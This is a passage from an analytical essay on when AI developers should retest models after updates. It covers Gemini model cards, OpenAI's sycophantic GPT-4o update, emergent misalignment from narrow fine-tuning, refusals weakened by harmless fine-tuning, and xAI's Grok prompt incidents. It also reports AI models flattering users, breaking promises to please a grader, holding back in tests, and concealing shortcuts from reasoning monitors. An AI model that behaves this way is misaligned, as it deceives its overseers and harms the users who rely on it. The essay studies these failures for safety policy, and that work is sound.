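Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on which promise is considered. Under the promise to assess risks before release, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of room. PauseAI has a stronger case under the promise to explain how governments are involved, if at all, in assessing the models. A company can keep that promise by saying that no government is involved yet, but Google left a direct question about it unanswered for months.

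### When an experimental release is a real category

Limited testing before a launch can uncover problems that in-house testers missed. A developer can give a model to a few hundred known people, watch what they do with it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Requiring a finished report first might discourage companies from running such trials. Some documentation is still feasible, as OpenAI showed in 2026 when it published a card for the limited trial of GPT-5.6.

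Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit that description well. Anyone could use it for free, and Google was promoting it as the best model available. In April, while the model was still in preview, Fortune reported that there were some limits on what users could do with it, but that Google was making it widely available to American college students. A developer can learn a good deal about its model from a trial open to the general public, but such a trial doesn't keep the model away from people who might misuse it.

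Google used the "experimental" label, which describes reliability, to decide when to publish information about danger. The label is useful to businesses because it means the model may change or disappear, so they shouldn't build an important product on it yet. But it is nearly irrelevant to severe risks, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same answers from the same weights under any label.

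Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote in its index, and the index has no card for the model. A model that stays experimental may therefore never get a card, however many people use it. Yet Google used its tests of the 2.0 generation to argue that 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous, and compared 2.5 with 2.0 Pro in the 2.5 card.

The better compromise is to publish a short card with the main dangerous-capability results on the day the public gets access, and a longer report later. Google has since adopted a similar practice.

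### Google's cards since Gemini 3

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* in November 2025, the same month it released the model. The card includes a table of results for each severe risk and links to a separate, longer report on them. Under "Model dependencies", Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This addresses whether the model is new, a question developers usually leave to their marketing departments.

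Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February 2026, describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and known limitations, and reports safety scores as changes from that model. Violations rose by 0.10 percentage points on text and 0.11 across languages, and fell by 0.33 on images. Staff who read the flagged answers found that nearly all the losses were false alarms or minor.

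Google nevertheless ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests again, mostly in Deep Think mode. This was considerably more testing than it had done for the May 2025 snapshot, and it revealed changes that the content-safety scores did not show. The average score on machine-learning research tasks, measured against human solutions, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use facts about its own set-up) that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google concluded that the model was still below every critical level. The model had passed the warning threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

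All this happened while 3.1 Pro was a preview. Verdict's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* reports that Google said it was releasing the model as a preview to validate recent changes before general availability. Google's developer documentation page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, uses the preview label and links to the card. Evidently a model can have a proper safety document before it is finished as a product.

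Reporting changes from a predecessor keeps a model card short, but readers can miss small losses that add up over several releases. Gemini 3 Pro did 0.2 points worse than 2.5 Pro on the multilingual safety test, and 3.1 Pro did slightly worse again. Google judged both declines to be minor, and the figures can't simply be added because the tests changed in between. Readers would need an occasional comparison with a much older model to detect any drift. The format has still spread to cheaper models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for a point release that July, names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model on which the release was based.

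Google published the safety documents for Gemini 4 Argon as it opened the model to the public. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post on 13 October that it was open to everyone. The model card and a post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), are also dated 13 October. The accompanying report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than 90 pages and covers misuse, safeguards and loss of control. It has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google had left outside testing out of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

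## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: changed behaviour without new capability

Google's critics wanted the company to publish its results on dangerous capabilities sooner. A month after the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for nearly a year, without changing its name. The update changed how the model treated people, and tests for dangerous capabilities had almost no chance of preventing its release.

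OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users found the new version sycophantic because it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode says the model endorsed harmful behaviour.

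Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for four or five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What OpenAI changed in training

In its first account, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback. It said it had adjusted the model's default personality using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

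The second account, published on 2 May, describes how OpenAI makes this kind of update through new post-training. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to prompts and several reward signals are used to score them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The mix of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

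The April update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a signal to a weighted mixture reduces the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same, and users may rate answers more highly for agreeing with them. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

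OpenAI called this an early assessment. It gave neither the weights nor the results of removing one change at a time, so the thumbs ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. OpenAI had tested the adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. This matters for any rule about updates because, if OpenAI's explanation is right, the problem arose from the combination, and even careful tests of each adjustment alone could not have found it.

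### Why a capability trigger would have missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The results of its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI tested for severe risks such as bioweapons only when a model was "potentially frontier". It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well.

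The update would very probably have passed OpenAI's full set of dangerous-capability tests if the company had run them. The old version of GPT-4o could already give extravagant praise when asked. The update made it do so unprompted, and a test of whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment doesn't measure that. A stricter capability threshold would not have helped either, because the update changed how the model behaved without making it more capable.

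OpenAI had already retested the model, so a broader trigger that required retesting after changes in behaviour would not have solved the problem. The company's tests did not cover the behaviour that went wrong, and its decision rule let favourable numbers outweigh the testers' unease. A reassessment trigger only ensures that an assessment starts, and someone still has to think of testing for the problem.

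### What OpenAI promised about later updates

In its first account, OpenAI promised to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, let more users try models before release, and test models more broadly. It also said it would let users choose from several default personalities.

The promises in the second account are more specific. OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking the launch. It would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if trials with users looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model early.

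OpenAI also admitted that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle, had not announced it proactively, and had put too little in the release notes. It wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would from then on announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and explain their known limitations.

This amounts to a promise to check the behaviour of every update, whatever its name or size. But OpenAI did not promise to publish a system card for each update, or scores that outsiders could compare with those of the previous version. For example, the release note for GPT-5.5 Instant's May 2026 update left out large changes in safety scores. OpenAI also still decides for itself how much flattery is too much, and it is hard to see how outsiders could tell whether it had blocked a launch that it should have blocked.

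### The case for capability as the trigger

The underlying dispute is over which should oblige a developer to reassess a model, a change in what it can do or a change in what it tends to do.

A model can't cause severe harm without the ability to do so. If it can't give useful help with a pathogen, it won't help make one, whatever the prompt, the user or the tendencies training may have given it. Evidence of inability is therefore more robust to later changes in behaviour than any other evidence.

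Developers can also measure ability against a threshold and leave a margin, as Google did with its early-warning levels for Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is no agreed threshold for flattery. A model that encourages a nervous job applicant may be showing the same tendency as one that encourages a bad investment, and whether the encouragement helps the applicant depends on their circumstances.

In practice, behaviour shifts with every update. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. If each had needed a full assessment, teams would soon have treated the assessments as a formality.

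These are good reasons not to run every test after every update, but weaker reasons to watch only capability, because they rely on capability being easier to measure than it is. Developers can test only for abilities they have thought of. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters because developers read that reasoning to monitor the model. Nobody knew this at release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Google had tested the model thoroughly, and no change to the model prompted the discovery.

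A capability score also depends on how hard the model tries. If a model recognises a test and holds back, the score understates what it can do, and whether it holds back is a matter of propensity. So even a developer who cares only about capability needs some evidence about behaviour, and needs it again if training has changed that behaviour. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on holding back in tests, within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

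### The case for propensity

A product with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of damage with ordinary abilities. If an update caused ChatGPT to encourage one in 10,000 of its 500 million users to do something harmful each week, that would be 50,000 people. This rate is hypothetical, as OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the April update harmed. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This shift in use changes the risk from a given tendency even if the model stays the same.

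Someone who favours capability triggers can accept all of this and still reply that the harms differ in kind, because OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic model in a day but nobody could recall a pathogen after its release. On this view, developers should handle flattery with quick monitoring and easy rollback, and save lengthy assessments for risks they can't reverse. This is a strong reply, since monitoring did work in April 2025, and faster than a month of extra tests would have.

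It worked, though, because the flattery was easy for users to notice, and they complained. Users would have much more trouble noticing a model that had become slightly more likely to hide its mistakes, or one that gave worse advice only to people in distress. Outsiders have particular trouble measuring such changes because they often can't tell which version they are testing. Withdrawing a version also doesn't help people who have already acted on its advice.

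### When a model is already past the threshold

A further argument for watching propensity starts from the premises of the capability side. A rough way to write the risk is:

chance of severe harm = chance that the model is able to cause it × chance that the ability leads to harm, given the safeguards and the model's behaviour

For a weak model, the first factor is close to zero, so the product stays small however the second changes. Capability testing works best in this situation. Once a model has passed a danger threshold, the first factor is no longer small, and the developer's case for releasing it has to rest on the second. The developer has to show that the model refuses dangerous requests, that filters stop what it doesn't refuse, and that it won't misuse the ability on its own. Post-training can change the refusals, the model's own conduct, and the kind of text the filters have to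 catch.

Under a rule based only on capability, such an update would need no new assessment. A model already rated dangerous would keep that rating even if its refusals had weakened, so the rule would be least sensitive for the most dangerous models. This worry was somewhat theoretical in April 2025, but it is less so now that GPT-6 Astra and other models have passed dangerous-capability thresholds.

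One reply is that some safeguards sit outside the weights, so a filter that blocks requests about nerve agents will still block them if the updated model complies more readily. This protects against misuse by users, but it helps less when an agent oversteps its permissions during a long task, because each message may look harmless on its own. The other reply is that developers can retest refusals without repeating the whole assessment. This seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement. Running an automated set of forbidden requests takes far less work than a study with virologists, so a developer can run the quick tests on every new snapshot and the more laborious ones when there is some sign that ability has grown. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which names propensities as a trigger, supports a similar approach.

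People still disagree about whether behaviour tests that take few resources are good enough, and whether a developer can skip even those when an update is small.

### Narrow training, broad effects

A developer deciding how much to test an update will naturally look at how much training went into it. Several experiments provide evidence on whether that is a good guide, but none follows an ordinary product update through a company's launch review, so we can't use them to estimate how often such updates go wrong.

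In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a follow-up on open models, gives the reported rate as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

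Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested how general the effect was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

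Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than the obviously wrong ones. The sets of correct answers did not cause it. Both kinds of training started from the same model and used the same number of examples on the same subjects, so the two updates would look about the same size in a training log, even though only one badly damaged the model's character.

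Further fine-tuning also reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained it on harmless examples. About 200 examples, a thirtieth of the number used in the original fine-tuning, were enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the comparison in newer models. It covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, one with 397 billion parameters. One version of each model was fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code, using the same recipe. Alignment scores fell after the insecure training in all four models. The test was small, with eight questions asked 30 times each, but the effect has not disappeared with larger models.

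Wang's team also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. From 2.1 million features, they picked the roughly 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, then strengthened and weakened each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment, especially one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the copies trained on bad answers behave better. That training appears to have strengthened a type of character the model had already learned in its original training, which would explain why a small amount of data had such a large effect.

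This finding could help developers decide when to retest a model. In the study, the toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and its activity sometimes rose before the 44 questions revealed any problem. A developer could check such features after every round of training and order a fuller assessment when the activity of one changes. This may not work for problems that nobody has catalogued yet, as was the case with sycophancy in OpenAI's launch process.

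It is doubtful how far this applies to a normal update. Developers don't set out to train their models on thousands of wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that humans had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

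Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce, with open models and tools, an earlier finding that models which learn to cheat in training become broadly misaligned. The models reliably learned to cheat and then showed egregious misalignment on some tests, but the rates were not high or consistent across all tests.

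The damage in these experiments was also easy to find. A developer who asked the 44 questions before launch would have noticed the answer about bank robbery. This is a reason to test every update, including small ones, but not a reason to distrust an update that has passed suitable tests.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

People rarely fine-tune models on bad data, but they often fine-tune them on harmless data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that this can also make models less safe. The paper is old for this field, and the models it studied are no longer advanced, but later work has supported its main finding.

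*RefusalGuard* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (eight billion) after further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems contain nothing unsafe, but the models still became substantially less safe than the originals. The decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

Fine-tuning seems to remove a model's refusals but not its ability to recognise harmful requests. In experiments on models that process sound, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusals, though the models could still detect that a request was harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a related explanation: fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. This would also explain why refusals return so easily after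 repair.

Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples, or training settings that change the weights too much. A careful team can mostly avoid the problem if the settings are the cause. But if a handful of odd examples can cause it, the team would have to find them among thousands of harmless ones, and testing the updated model would be safer.

The *RefusalGuard* method preserved refusals much better after the mathematics training, but it may reduce mathematical performance. In a separate experiment with harmful training data, a Qwen model with this protection scored 63.5% on GSM8K, compared with 72.5% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. A business that wants its model to be good at mathematics could be tempted to switch the protection off.

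These studies mostly concern small open models and training data with no examples of refusals. A company updating its own flagship model can include safety examples in the training data and check refusals before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The results are more worrying for the many businesses that adapt somebody else's model and assume the original system card still applies.

### Later snapshots that side with the grader

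So far the tests have at least been able to detect the change. But according to a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model's behaviour in tests might become a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere as training goes on.

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or what it thinks the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) overcame this problem by changing what the models believed.

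The researchers took snapshots from different stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it.

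Each copy was then given a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, over about 300 runs per condition.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
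| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences, much more than the early snapshot's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The team also ran a larger experiment on matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. It covered four snapshots, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each, on 14 sets of programming tasks. The late snapshots favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law more strongly than the early ones did. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later snapshots were simply better at learning from documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

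The right-hand column of the table shows a problem for anyone who relies on behaviour tests. When both snapshots believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise less often than the early one. A developer comparing them under those conditions would have concluded that further training had made the model more honest. Højmark and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a reward-seeking model may score well in alignment tests and then behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

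That conclusion goes further than the o3 results alone support. Before it read any invented documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time, so a plain test would have caught it easily. The danger would come from a model that had learned from safety training only that graders reward honesty. The study did not test such a model. It covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and its method alters the model it is meant to measure.

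Newer models show scattered signs of the same thing. Højmark's team cites a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the outside evaluator METR found the model hiding exploits in its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In about 5% of sampled episodes from a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still in training, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

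The main lesson for a rule about updates concerns continued training on capabilities. All the o3 snapshots came from one run, and a developer could easily have described a later one as the same model with more practice at programming. The team suggests measuring how strongly the grader influences the model throughout training, which would give developers a warning they can't get from ordinary scores.

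### A misapplied penalty at Google

In October 2026 Google described a mistake of its own that had a similar result. Dragan and Popa explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, so the model was also penalised for mentioning shortcuts.

Cheng quotes the relevant passage from the longer Gemini 4 Argon report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth.

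In a similar run that Google did after hiding the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the penalty, and not just because it grew less talkative with practice. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run was small and, in Google's words, "not part of any production model". Nobody has shown that a mistake like this one got through a launch review and reached users. It resembles the GPT-4o case because a fault in what training rewarded changed the model's behaviour without obviously changing its abilities. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have recorded a large improvement, but Google could see otherwise because it had also examined the solutions. A developer that retests an updated model needs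 at least some measures that check the finished work without relying on the model's own account of how it was done.

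## Grok's prompts, GPT-5's router and ChatGPT agent: safety changes without new weights

Training produced both OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o and the effects of Google's misapplied penalty. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour just as visibly without training, by rewriting its instructions, sending requests to a different model or giving it new tools. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two public failures in 2025 that it traced to instructions alone.

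### The unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to users on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what people had asked. One user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got an account of farm murders and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

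VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement that xAI posted late the next day. According to the statement, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on the US west coast. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the wording or give an end time, but Platformer reports that the replies stopped within a few hours.

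xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. None of these is a safety test. A rule requiring tests after every prompt change would probably have made little difference, because whoever made the edit had already got round a rule requiring review.

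Openness about prompts had worked once before. In February, users reading Grok's prompt noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line once they pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the edit and took the quick fix as a sign that the system was working. But users can catch a bad instruction this way only after it has gone live, and only if they can see the prompt.

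### The July incident and the unpublished instructions

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and offered detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting the user, Jewish Insider reported. xAI apologised at the end of that week and explained that, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had unexpectedly added a set of old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of this explanation. xAI switched the bot off some 16 hours after the update, at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, according to the copy of the full statement on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*.

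xAI experimented with the added instructions, including by removing parts to see what changed (ablation). It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the answer engaging. Under these lines, Grok echoed the hate speech in a thread when it should have refused to join in. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer might well have approved each one. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

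xAI already had a procedure for testing the whole system. According to its statement, it tests a new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the combination, including the bot's special prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X. It did not say whether the 7 July update went through these tests. Either the update skipped them or they missed the problem. The first seems likelier, since staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and the update was to surrounding code, which nobody may have thought of as a change to Grok's behaviour.

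Afterwards, xAI deleted the old instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies to confirm that the fix worked. It also added monitoring and pre-release checks, and said it would publish the bot's new prompt.

Lawmakers Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer doubted that instructions fully explained the posts, and asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training data and weights. In an August letter obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered that the incident involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". In support of its account, xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, though this was the company's own finding. Both sides may be right, because instructions can bring out a tendency that is already in the weights. Musk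 called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a model at least as much as its instructions. Either way, tests of the model alone would have given the same scores on 7 July and 8 July.

In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked whether evaluations before the 14 May and 4 July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism. The lawmakers' question makes sense only if xAI evaluated Grok before each change. But by xAI's account, the May edit bypassed review altogether, and the July fault came three days after the 4 July update.

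xAI published Grok's prompts, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in their public history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live.

A week after the incident, xAI edited its prompts again, this time for the new Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) recorded that xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked". The fault had appeared without any update, because the web had changed and the model could search it. A reassessment triggered only by updates would miss this kind of change, so a developer also has to monitor the product between updates.

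### How a routing rule changes the model a user meets

In ChatGPT, GPT-5's router sends each message to either the fast model or the reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it may need and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". The response then reflects the chosen model's knowledge, refusals and weaknesses.

Suppose OpenAI raises the difficulty at which GPT-5's router switches to the reasoning model. Users whose messages fall between the old and new thresholds now get answers from the fast model instead, although OpenAI has tested both models and changed neither.

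In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported safety scores for each model but not for the router or the mix of models that users encountered. Scores can differ widely between models. On jailbreaks asking for help with non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%, so the fast model failed about 13 times as often. Outside testers also attacked the finished product in ChatGPT, which covers some of what tests on separate models miss.

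A routing change can also affect which filters check a message. OpenAI said its biology filters covered all traffic to the reasoning model and its mini version, but did not mention the fast model. There is also no single ranking of the models from safest to most dangerous. The mini reasoning model did better than the full one at simulated network attacks and, with hints, was the first to complete an attack on a mock online shop.

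A small example with invented numbers shows how the mixture matters. One model fails a safety test 1% of the time and another fails it 4% of the time. If the router sends 20% of requests to the weaker model, the system's failure rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

If a new rule sends 60% of requests there, the rate becomes:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%

The system now fails 75% more often, although its weights haven't changed. A developer that knows each model's failure rate and logs the share of requests sent to each model can calculate this increase without running new tests.

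The calculation assumes that the redirected requests are typical, but routers are designed to treat requests differently. Suppose one message in a hundred comes from someone in acute distress, and the developer moves only those messages from the weaker model to the stronger one. The failure rate for those messages falls from 4% to 1%, but the overall rate falls by only 0.03 percentage points. Moving them the other way by mistake would raise the overall rate just as little, so a developer needs separate figures for sensitive subjects.

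### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

OpenAI soon made a change of this kind. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, it said it would send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It explained that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to jailbreak.

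By 28 September OpenAI was testing the new routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions about GPT-4o by writing that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's reasons for the change concerned safety in general, and its evidence on distress was less encouraging. Before GPT-5's release, Microsoft's red team found that the reasoning model had room to improve at detecting and responding to some situations in which a person seemed to be in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this matched its own findings on earlier models. The reasoning model may still have been the better choice, but when OpenAI announced the plan, it published no comparison of its models in such conversations and no figure for how many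 people in distress the router would fail to recognise.

OpenAI published scores for its 3 October update to the default model. It therefore documented the new weights more fully than the new routing, although both changed the answers that people in distress received.

OpenAI has also changed what information from earlier conversations ChatGPT can use. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about past signs of danger that ChatGPT may see later if they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully, so the update changed the model as well as the system around it. But a safety assessment that uses only single conversations would not test the summaries.

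### ChatGPT agent and the effect of tools

On 17 July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined the research skills of one earlier product with the remote web browser of another, and added a terminal for running code and access to outside accounts such as Google Drive.

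OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for a release. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm and called the decision precautionary. On the summary page for its *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI also said it had added safeguards because of the product's wider reach and its terminal. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision to act without waiting for proof.

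ChatGPT agent had new tools, but OpenAI also called it a new model in the same family as o3, so the case can't show how much the tools contributed. In later tests reported in the GPT-5 card, the agent with web browsing scored higher than any other OpenAI model listed there, including GPT-5, on questions about repairing published laboratory procedures. o3 remained the best at questions about laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. These results are what one would expect if browsing helped the agent a lot, although differences in training could also explain them.

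The new safeguards worked in two stages. A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model judged whether the answer gave dangerous help and could block it. In tests that OpenAI repeated in the GPT-5 card, the first stage caught 96% of biology conversations, and the second caught about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. About a third of what the second stage flagged in that set was harmless. Treating a system as High can therefore keep harmless answers from honest biologists, which is one reason a developer might hesitate to do it for every new tool.

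### More attempts and more computing time

Test results can also depend on the number of attempts. In its original tests, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a simulated attack that required it to gain extra privileges on a small network. When OpenAI repeated the test for the GPT-5 card with 30 attempts, the agent succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the better result to the larger number of attempts.

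If the true success rate is one in 30, a tester who stops after 16 attempts has a (29/30)¹⁶, or about 58%, chance of missing the ability. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts will almost certainly find it. A developer that raises the number of attempts or the computing time a customer can buy may therefore expose abilities that the original tests were too short to find.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing at higher settings than it offers customers. OpenAI ran GPT-5's severe-risk tests with verbosity, which controls output length, set higher than customers could select. OpenAI could therefore raise the customer limit somewhat without new tests, but the existing tests don't cover a change of method, such as running many lines of thought in parallel.

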